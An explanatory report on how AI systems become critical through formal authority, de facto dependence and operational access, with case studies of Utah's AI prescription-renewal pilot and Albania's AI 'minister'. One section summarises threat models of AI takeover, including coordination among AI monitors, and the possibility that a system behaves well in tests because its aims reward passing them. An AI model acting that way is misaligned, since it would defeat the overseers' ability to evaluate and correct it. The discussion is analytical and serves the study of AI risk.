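# Formal authority, de facto dependence and operational access: three ways an AI system becomes critical

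## What makes an AI system critical, and three ways it happens

An AI system is critical when its errors, misbehaviour or loss would do serious harm before anyone could fix the problem. The term covers software as different as a program that ranks patients in an emergency department and a coding assistant that holds the password to a company's database. The software need not be especially intelligent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of catastrophic risk, observes that fairly limited systems can become hard to control once organisations deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to important decisions.

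How critical an AI system is depends on how much harm would follow if it erred, misbehaved or disappeared, and on how quickly people could notice and undo the problem. For example, suppose a hospital uses triage software that reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and assigns a category of urgency, and it marks a man with chest pain as able to wait. If a nurse looks at him two minutes later and moves him up the queue, the mistake has delayed his care by two minutes. If nobody looks at him for four hours, the same mistake may lead to his death, which no later correction can undo.

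An AI system is critical to the extent that the harm it can cause is grave and would take effect or become permanent before somebody noticed the error and reversed it. Deleting an appointment list that is backed up every hour is a nuisance, whereas the harm to a wrongly discharged patient may be irreversible. A tool that never errs can also be critical if it goes offline one night and the staff on duty can no longer sort patients without it. Two hospitals may therefore buy identical software and only one of them end up with a critical system.

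### The three routes

*Formal authority* is a right to make decisions, expressly granted by a law, contract, regulator or organisation. The triage tool has it if the hospital's protocol makes the category the tool assigns final.

*De facto dependence* is reliance on AI output that people no longer check or could no longer replace, regardless of the formal rules. In this version of the hospital, the protocol leaves the decision to the nurse, but on crowded nights she confirms each suggested category with one click. After a few years of this, the department may have nobody left who can sort forty patients quickly without the AI.

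*Operational access* is what a system can technically do with its credentials, permissions and connections, whether or not anyone has authorized it. The triage tool has operational access if its account on the hospital network can write to patient records. It could then overwrite a recorded allergy or close a case, even if hospital policy forbids both.

De facto dependence is partly psychological. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available information shows that it is wrong. A nurse shows this bias if she sees a grey, sweating patient and still accepts the tool's category of "can wait". The outcome also depends on the tool when a nurse accepts the category because she has no time to look at the patient, even though she shows no bias.

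Real systems often combine the routes. Each can also exist without the other two, as three versions of the tool show.

| Route present | The tool's formal role | What the staff do | What its account can do | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority only | Its category is final | Examine every patient, log disagreements, could take over tomorrow | Show a category, which a clerk enters | The written protocol |
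| De facto dependence only | It advises and the nurse decides | Confirm without looking and could not cope without it | Show a category | The staff's behaviour, above all when the advice is wrong |
| Operational access only | None; the hospital is still testing it | Sort patients themselves and ignore the tool | Overwrite any patient record | The account's permission settings |

In the version with formal authority alone, the staff examine everyone and can see the tool's errors, but under the protocol they cannot act on them until somebody grants an exception or withdraws the tool's right to decide. The longer that takes, the more critical the tool is, even though the staff's checks may make it look harmless. In the version with access alone, nobody relies on the tool, so perhaps nobody is watching it.

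### Mistakes that leave no second attempt

A hospital that loses a patient to a triage error can change its procedures for the next patient. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims fit human intentions, argue that people would have no such chance after a failure with a sufficiently powerful system, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

In the usual version of the argument, developers eventually build a system with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, safety can rest on the limits of what the system can do, but afterwards it depends on the system's motives. If the developers have misjudged those motives, nobody will be able to study the failure and build a better system.

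The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the main point but qualifies it. He argues that an action is a critical try if it relies on an assumption and would be disastrous if that assumption were false. Drinking from a bottle of water is one, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. An irreversible failure is therefore alarming only if it is also reasonably likely. People also keep learning from smaller failures. For instance, they might catch a system attempting a takeover and study it. And engineers have sometimes succeeded on the first try at very hard things, such as the moon landing, after long practice in similar settings with lower stakes.

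Researchers disagree about whether practice of this kind carries over to AI. Some propose testing alignment methods in sealed simulations, where a design can fail any number of times without causing harm. Sceptics reply that some behaviour may appear only in larger models, that a method that works in simulation must still be implemented correctly outside it, and that nobody will know beforehand which try is the critical one. A system might also behave well in tests because its aims give it reason to pass them. How much weight the "first critical try" deserves depends on how closely tests can resemble the situation that matters, which remains unsettled.

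Carlsmith also asks who would hold the decisive advantage. In the *unilateral* case, a single AI system could take over without help from any other AI. In the *coordination* case, no single system could take over, but a set of them could coordinate to do so. In the *correlation* case, systems seek power independently, without coordinating, and people are disempowered because too many systems do this for anyone to correct.

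Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid the unilateral case by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. Coordination is harder to rule out, because the obvious way to restrain a powerful AI is to have other powerful AIs watch it, and those AIs may then hold the advantage jointly. One remedy is to deny the systems the means to coordinate, such as unmonitored communication channels, but this does not prevent correlated misbehaviour. Carlsmith argues that if the systems must all misbehave within a short period to do irreparable damage, the coincidence is less likely, though a war or one system's visible attempt could set off many at once. If their misbehaviour can be spread over a long period and still prove fatal, it requires less coincidence, but people also have longer to notice and repair each case. Speed and reversibility therefore determine how dangerous the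 correlation case is, much as they determine how critical a triage tool is. Correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, is a more ordinary form of this case and requires no pursuit of power.

All of this concerns systems that do not yet exist, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence of serious harm is not evidence of a complete path to existential harm. They describe one path with no dramatic event, in which people delegate more and more, institutions come to depend on the result, and human influence shrinks until it can't realistically be restored. They add that delegation alone would not be enough, since people may keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing the systems.

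### Formal and real authority

Economists studied the gap between formal and real authority long before the question arose for AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In one of its examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by their divisions.

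Their model has a boss, called the principal, and a subordinate, called the agent. (In economics an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else. In computing the word now means an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps.) The two face several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. One is best for the boss and earns her a profit *B*. One is best for the subordinate and gives him a private benefit *b*, such as an easier job or a better career. Some are bad enough that someone who hasn't investigated would rather do nothing than pick at random.

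The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability through effort, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. The boss has formal authority, so she makes the choice. With probability *E* she knows the projects' worth and takes her own favourite. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only the subordinate knows. He proposes his favourite, and she accepts it because she can't tell the projects apart herself and his is worth something to her on average. With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither knows, and no project goes ahead.

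So the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Let *e* be 0.9 and let the boss grow steadily less informed:

| Boss is informed (*E*) | Boss decides | Subordinate in effect decides, (1 − *E*)*e* | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The subordinate's control grows ninefold while the organisation chart stays the same. If the boss is a nurse and the subordinate is the triage tool, the table describes a department that gradually becomes de facto dependent on the tool while its protocol stays unchanged.

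Holding *e* at 0.9 simplifies the original model, in which the subordinate works until his marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *E*)*b* and so investigates more as the boss investigates less. With a simple quadratic cost of effort and *b* = 1, his probability of being informed would equal 1 − *E*, and his real authority would rise from 0.01 to 0.81. For software, a fixed *e* is arguably the better assumption, because a triage tool works the same way whether or not a nurse checks its output.

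The model's account of the boss's own effort is its most useful part for understanding AI. She investigates until her marginal cost equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is her best possible profit, *e* is the probability that the subordinate is informed, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of *B* she can expect from his favourite project. If α is 0.9 and the subordinate is informed half the time, each unit of probability that she is informed herself is worth 0.55*B* to her. If he is informed nine times in ten, it is worth 0.19*B*. The better informed he is, the less reason she has to investigate, so real authority can pass to him even if she is neither lazy nor biased. Aghion and Tirole add other conditions that have the same effect, including an overloaded boss and a decision too urgent for a thorough investigation, both of which occur in emergency departments.

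They also consider the case in which the subordinate acts first and the boss can reverse his choice later, at a cost. She reverses it only when the loss from his choice exceeds that cost. Otherwise she lets the project stand, even though she would have chosen differently. A right to overrule therefore offers little protection when reversal is costly, which is one reason to count reversibility as part of criticality.

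Above all, the model leaves out access. The subordinate can propose projects but can carry out only the one the boss picks. An AI system with write permission to patient records can change a file even if nobody gave it the right to decide and nobody accepted its advice.

The boss-and-subordinate model omits other things that matter for AI. The subordinate either knows the projects perfectly or knows that he is ignorant, in which case he recommends doing nothing. But a language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. An informed boss always acts on what she knows, so automation bias cannot arise. The boss also never loses the skill to manage alone, although losing that skill is half of what de facto dependence means.

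### Dividing decisions between a person and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to this model. The head of an organisation must now give the final decision to either a human employee or the AI. The AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability *E* and costs nothing to run once it exists. The employee learns about the projects with probability *e*, which depends on his effort, and he is biased towards the project he prefers. Whichever of the two does not make the final decision passes its findings to the other.

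The employee's effort depends on who decides. If the AI decides, the employee works until his marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*. If the employee decides, he works until it equals (1 − β*E*)*b*, where β is the share of his best possible benefit that he can expect from the project the AI recommends. With the same quadratic cost, *b* = 1 and β = 0.5, suppose the AI improves from *E* = 0.5 to 0.9. The employee's probability of knowing anything drops from 0.5 to 0.1 under AI authority, and from 0.75 to 0.55 under his own.

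A person who keeps the final decision stays more alert than one who loses it, but still becomes less alert as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". In their model, requiring a human to make every final decision slows the drift into dependence but does not stop it.

A better AI can therefore also leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the AI decides and α is 0.8. Without any AI, the organisation earns 0.80*B* because the employee works hard. With an AI that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time, it earns about 0.69*B*, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI makes up for. The organisation gains from the AI only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. Athey and her co-authors conclude that, to keep employees investigating, an organisation might sensibly keep an AI less reliable than it could be, or let employees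 decide and give them an AI whose choices they dislike. They call the first kind of AI "unreliable" and the second "antagonistic".

These results are theoretical and use no data, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly real people's effort responds to a better tool. The AI in the basic model serves the organisation's interests perfectly and makes no recommendation when it has found nothing, though an extension allows for one that sometimes recommends the wrong project. In an account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey explains the practical concern behind the work, which is that organisations need new ways to motivate people once AI does parts of their jobs.

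### Being able to act and being permitted to act

Computer security includes a definition of access, which the economic models lack. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer. To authorise someone is to grant that access, and a permission is a particular form of it, such as reading a file rather than writing to it. In this sense, authorisation happens inside the computer. A hospital's lawyers may forbid the triage tool to alter records, but if an administrator has given the tool's account permission to write, the computer will accept the alteration.

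The best-known remedy is the principle of least privilege. In its original wording, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced for a university course in *Principles*, Levchenko, 2017). Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage an accident or error can do and reduces the number of programs that anyone must examine when investigating possible misuse. Under this principle, the triage tool would get permission only to read vital signs and fill in the suggested category. A password, key or token that permits more than its holder's task requires, as in the PocketOS deletion, is called an over-privileged credential.

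A companion principle from Saltzer and Schroeder is that systems should refuse access unless somebody has expressly permitted it. If the designers of such a system make a mistake, it tends to shut out someone with a legitimate need, who soon complains. If a system instead allows access by default, a mistake tends to let the wrong person in. Nobody may notice this during normal use, so overly broad permissions can persist for years.

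Professional norms largely keep human staff from doing things they are able, but not permitted, to do. A hospital porter may have keys to rooms he knows he should not enter. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that automated systems need explicit controls instead. Where such controls are missing or incomplete, "capability and authority collapse", and the system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

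Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to older software because it requires somebody to know what permissions a job needs. As Bucci and Lu point out, agents built on language models work out their approach as they go, so nobody may be able to list those permissions in advance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends replacing standing credentials with permissions for a single task. Each permission would name the resource, the operation, any limits on amounts, an expiry date and the approval it needs. An agent that passed work to another could not give it broader permissions than it had received itself.

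An approval scheme still needs someone entitled to give the approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person can widen an agent's technical access by approving a request in Slack. The approval takes effect at once, and the system doesn't record which legal instrument, if any, entitled the person to give it. Operational access can therefore grow through a series of small approvals without a matching grant of formal authority.

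### Similar distinctions in the papers of 2026

Several papers from 2026 draw one or more of these distinctions, mostly without reference to one another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the most formal account of the difference between ability and permission. It separates the actions an agent is technically capable of from the agent's assigned role, and sets a ceiling on the agent's authority that only the person or organisation behind it can declare. Neither a capability nor a role can raise that ceiling. For example, an agent assigned the role of research analyst may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker but have no authority to place it. *ARC* (2026), which covers robots, gives an example close to the hospital one, in which the ability to administer medication does not by itself authorise a machine to do so in a clinic. It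 also raises the burden of proof as autonomy increases, on the ground that a highly autonomous machine can do harm at scale before anybody can intervene.

Other papers examine the difference between having a formal right over a decision and influencing it. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Human approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality, particularly under automation bias. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole directly, arguing that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. He adds that some of that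 authority may lie outside the organisation, because the vendor has already limited which recommendations the system will produce. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) argue that delegation and organisational rules can give machine outputs authority, whether or not the system has anything like a human understanding of its role.

The papers differ on what to call a recommendation that everyone follows. Bucci and Lu hold that a system that only gives advice exercises no authority, because authority requires a system to commit resources or change something. This is a clear rule for engineers deciding where to place a control. But under it, the triage tool that nobody checks has no authority, even though it has more influence than anyone in the department. De facto dependence therefore needs its own category.

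The papers treat these distinctions conceptually. They define terms, propose designs or review earlier literature, but do not count how often one route occurs without the others. Park reports experiments on four language models, but they measure how far a model's recommendations can shift under pressure, not whether managers in real firms have lost control. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classic theories of delegation largely predate modern AI and do not consider organisations in which an AI model is one of the decision-makers.

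The closest thing to a measure is a score proposed by Shariff (2026) in *The Authority Resolution Framework*. It would measure the gap between an organisation's documented authority and the authority its people actually exercise, using decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured interviews. Shariff treats software permissions as a separate layer that has to match both documented and exercised authority. He says the method has not been validated, and that a pilot is planned but has not yet been run.

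## Utah's grant of authority to an AI to renew prescriptions

In October 2025, Utah authorized Doctronic, a health technology company, to use its AI system to renew prescriptions, a decision state law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The state granted this formal authority in stages. The system may act without prior approval only after physicians have reviewed a set number of its recommendations. A year later, physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

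A pharmacist can dispense the refills that remain on a valid prescription, but once they run out, only a licensed prescriber can renew it. Michelle Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors do much of this renewal work unpaid and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. She concludes that the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal.

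### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI products. The agency that regulates the relevant profession must also sign any suspension. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's clinicians.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides in its central clause that Doctronic "may, using its artificial intelligence technology, authorize the renewal" of a Utah resident's verified prescription. All three parties had signed the contract by 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The right belongs to the company, which exercises it through its software.

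Most of the other concessions are promises not to enforce existing rules. The division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It will accept the system's questionnaire as an adequate clinical history under the state's telehealth law, and it excuses the system from that law's requirement to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It will also take no action for unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, as long as the clinician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

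Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of eligible drugs had 192, from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, diabetes tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed two, a headache medicine containing butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, leaving 190.

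A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it must pass the patient to a physician. Patients can ask for a human at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

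Utah can waive only its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic falls under its jurisdiction. The company regards its product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Another edition of the same story, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), adds that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

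### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, a harmed patient keeps every ordinary legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company must cover any losses the two state agencies suffer from claims about its work. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every AI renewal goes out under a physician's name and licence, and companies in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The October 2025 agreement has no insurance clause, but Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI.

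The state tells the public that an accountable physician is behind every order and that the physician's licensing standards are unchanged. Yet in the agreement, the division promises not to discipline the physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI decided. A patient could still sue the physician, the company or both.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but courts have not yet had to decide whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility. She also considers most of the drugs on the list low risk.

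### Three phases

The agreement hands over authority in three steps.

| Phase | Patients covered in the signed agreement | What physicians review | What happens when the AI approves a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before anything reaches a pharmacy | A physician decides whether to send it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The prescription goes straight to the pharmacy |
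| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The prescription goes straight to the pharmacy |

In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the medicine. In phase two, the patient may already have the medicine when the physician reviews the file, and the agreement sets no deadline for that review. In phase three, physicians review at most one renewal in ten, apart from those that a patient, a pharmacist or the system itself flags. If the system made two dangerous mistakes in a month, a random 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time. The system becomes more critical with each phase, even if the software stays the same, because people would notice its errors later.

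The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. Doctronic's founders described a similar rule to Fortune in January 2026, when the threshold in the signed agreement was still 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

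Some press coverage described the later phases as if they had already begun. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". ABC News reported the same day that doctors were reviewing every order, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. That had not happened by October, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, stated that a doctor still had to approve each recommendation. The agreement provides for renewal without prior review in a later phase.

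### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

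For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| The AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72 | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate to a physician | 28 | 19 | 9 (thought it overly cautious) |

The first physician therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of cases. The two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. An unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time and may delay the medicine, while a wrong recommendation could leave someone on a drug that harms them.

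Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 86% to 94% if it came from 180 recommendations, but about 77% to 97% if it came from 36.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of recommendations. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information. This procedure could only raise the score, because the second physician did not review the cases in which the first had agreed with the AI, some of which might have deserved a challenge. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which raised the figure from 91% to 97%, so many of the disagreements were probably matters of judgement and not clear mistakes.

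A three-month update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

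All the five-month figures come from physicians who work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The physicians could also see the system's recommendations when they judged them. Their agreement is evidence that the system did not regularly propose renewals that a doctor would immediately reject. It can't show what they would have decided without the recommendations, because automation bias may have influenced them.

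The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement with it also couldn't reveal a fact it had failed to collect. If a patient forgot to mention a failing kidney and the AI didn't ask the right question, the physician and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, lists improved requirements for such records among the changes to the pilot.

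The same presentation reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which reviewers agree with each other would be a better benchmark than 100%, because doctors often differ over reasonable choices. But a fair comparison needs two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently, and the second physician in the five-month results saw only disputed ones. Yesil (2026) similarly argues in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement on review measures compliance with a protocol and does not prove that automated renewals prevent harm over time. A stronger test would have physicians decide from the full record before seeing the AI's answer, and would then follow the patients.

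### What 250 clean reviews would establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one medication group and find no harmful error. This would be reassuring, but it would not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of 250 renewals in a row without a harmful error is (1 − *p*)^250. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

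(1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

A perfect record over 250 cases is therefore compatible with a harmful error rate of up to about 1.2%, or one renewal in 84. (The "rule of three", a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, gives the same answer.) At that rate, about 120 of every 10,000 renewals would contain a harmful error.

The same formula gives the chance that a flawed system would pass with a clean record.

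| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of none in 250 renewals |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 200 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% |

To put the upper bound below one in 1,000, physicians would need about 3,000 reviews without a harmful error. If reviews of the first 250 patients and phase two's 1,000 found no harmful errors, the bound would fall to about 0.24%. But the phase-two patients could receive their medicine before anyone had checked the decision.

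Counting by medication group is stricter than counting 250 cases overall, but it can still leave individual drugs almost untested. The original drug list has nine classes, and the class for drugs that prevent blood clots includes aspirin, apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the state treated that class as one group and only 25 of the group's 250 renewals were for rivaroxaban, a clean record would put the upper bound for rivaroxaban alone at about 11%.

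The calculation also generously assumes that the reviewers would have caught every harmful error and that the cases are independent. Unblinded reviewers working from the AI's own notes might have missed some errors. The new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost at once for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

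The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it too cautious. That may well be sensible, but a more permissive version would make decisions that the earlier reviews had not tested.

Whether an error rate of 1.2% would be acceptable depends partly on the alternative. Doctors make mistakes too, and Doctronic points out in its proposal to the state that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. People also come to harm when they run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. The published results don't compare the AI with ordinary renewals, so they don't show whether it does better or worse. The signed agreement lists how often the system agrees with physicians as a measure for phase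 one, but sets no minimum score.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, recommended immediate suspension of the programme in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. They warned that patients could otherwise stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

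The state refused the next day. The heads of the two agencies replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that it had written the letter outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

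The state's main reply holds only for phase one. Once the AI can send a prescription to a pharmacy without a physician reviewing it first, the board's argument needs a direct answer. Doctronic says its questionnaire provides the assessment the board wants because it covers side effects, interactions and changes in health. The two sides disagree about whether a patient's answers to software can replace a clinician's judgement, and the five-month figures cannot settle that.

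In May, the consumer group Public Citizen raised a related objection. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that in several pilots of this design human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A staged grant does work this way. Its supporters would answer that one reason for using the AI was to save physicians time, and that checking every case forever would save them little.

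Relations between the state and the board have since improved. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

### Scope creep and the pilot's status

Mello's other worry is scope creep. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, she argues in the commentary that TechTarget summarises, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the scrutiny it met at the start. She expects the same of public policy, where approval of one narrow use can soon lead to a much larger presence of AI in health care than anybody first intended. (Mello now appears on the state's list of outside advisers on health care AI.)

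Utah's programme has expanded quickly. Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements for prescription renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements the state announced on 5 October, including August AI's. Another, with Nolla Health, lets an AI write new prescriptions for the first time, for mild to moderate acne, whereas Doctronic may only renew prescriptions that a clinician started. The state's presentation to the medical board mentions about 40 further proposals. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once it has shown that the system is safe.

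The state has also tightened its conditions as it has widened the programme, which counts against the simplest version of Mello's worry. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, August AI's agreement adds a drug list graded by risk, clearer liability terms and third-party evaluation. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each acne prescription. To leave that stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Under the same 95% rule, Doctronic would fail on the first physician's verdict (91%) but pass on the combined verdict of both (97%), so Utah would need to specify which verdict counts.

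Doctronic's original 12-month term ran to 24 October 2026. According to the office's published answers as of that month, the office still has to decide on any continuation, and renewal is not automatic. The office would also have to approve a move to phase two.

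## An AI minister in Albania and an AI board member in Kazakhstan

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement (government purchasing). Three weeks later Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with a vote. There is less evidence of power behind these titles than behind Utah's permission for an AI to renew prescriptions, although the titles sound grander. Albania's decree makes the prime minister responsible for Diella but doesn't list any decisions Diella may make, and SKAI has reportedly voted with the human directors on almost everything.

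### What Albania's decree grants

Diella first appeared in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025), the government created it with Microsoft, and it helped people navigate the site and obtain official documents.

Rama gave Diella a much larger role when he introduced his new cabinet on 11 September. bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), says Diella would assess each bid independently and objectively, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Taken literally, that would give Diella a lot of formal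 authority, because whoever assesses the bids largely determines who receives the state's money.

The legal text is much narrower. Article 2 of the president's decree, as translated by AI World, makes Rama responsible for setting up Diella and for how it functions. The clause doesn't specify any decision that Diella may take or require any official to follow its assessments.

DW reports that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September and has no legal existence under the constitution. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* describes the decrees as creating a virtual ministry led by Diella. According to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), Begaj himself stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether the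 arrangement violated the constitution.

AI World dates the decree to 12 September, but Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates it to 19 September. The earlier date is more plausible for the clause about Diella, because Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) quoted a version of that clause on the 12th.

Rama has also described Diella's role more narrowly than the announcement did. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, from February 2026, quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions. Diella would process data and return answers quickly, which it did better than people. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told the newspaper that Diella's purpose was to detect irregularities among bidding companies and determine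 whether they qualified to compete. That could still matter a great deal, because a company excluded at this stage cannot win. How much power Diella had would depend on whether an official could reinstate the company.

### Whether Diella has evaluated a tender

In November 2026 the Albanian government presented a new model of central purchasing for its ministries. The official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that technology will support every stage while decision-making remains human. But in his speech Rama described a very broad role for Diella. It would assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to collect the documents themselves. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. These plans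 are compatible with human decision-making if officials can reject what Diella produces and have the time and information to do so.

Nearly all of this described future plans. Rama said the government was ready to begin building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella "is being prepared" for the work. Other official statements from the same autumn give different start dates.

| Date of statement | Speaker | What was promised |
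|---|---|---|
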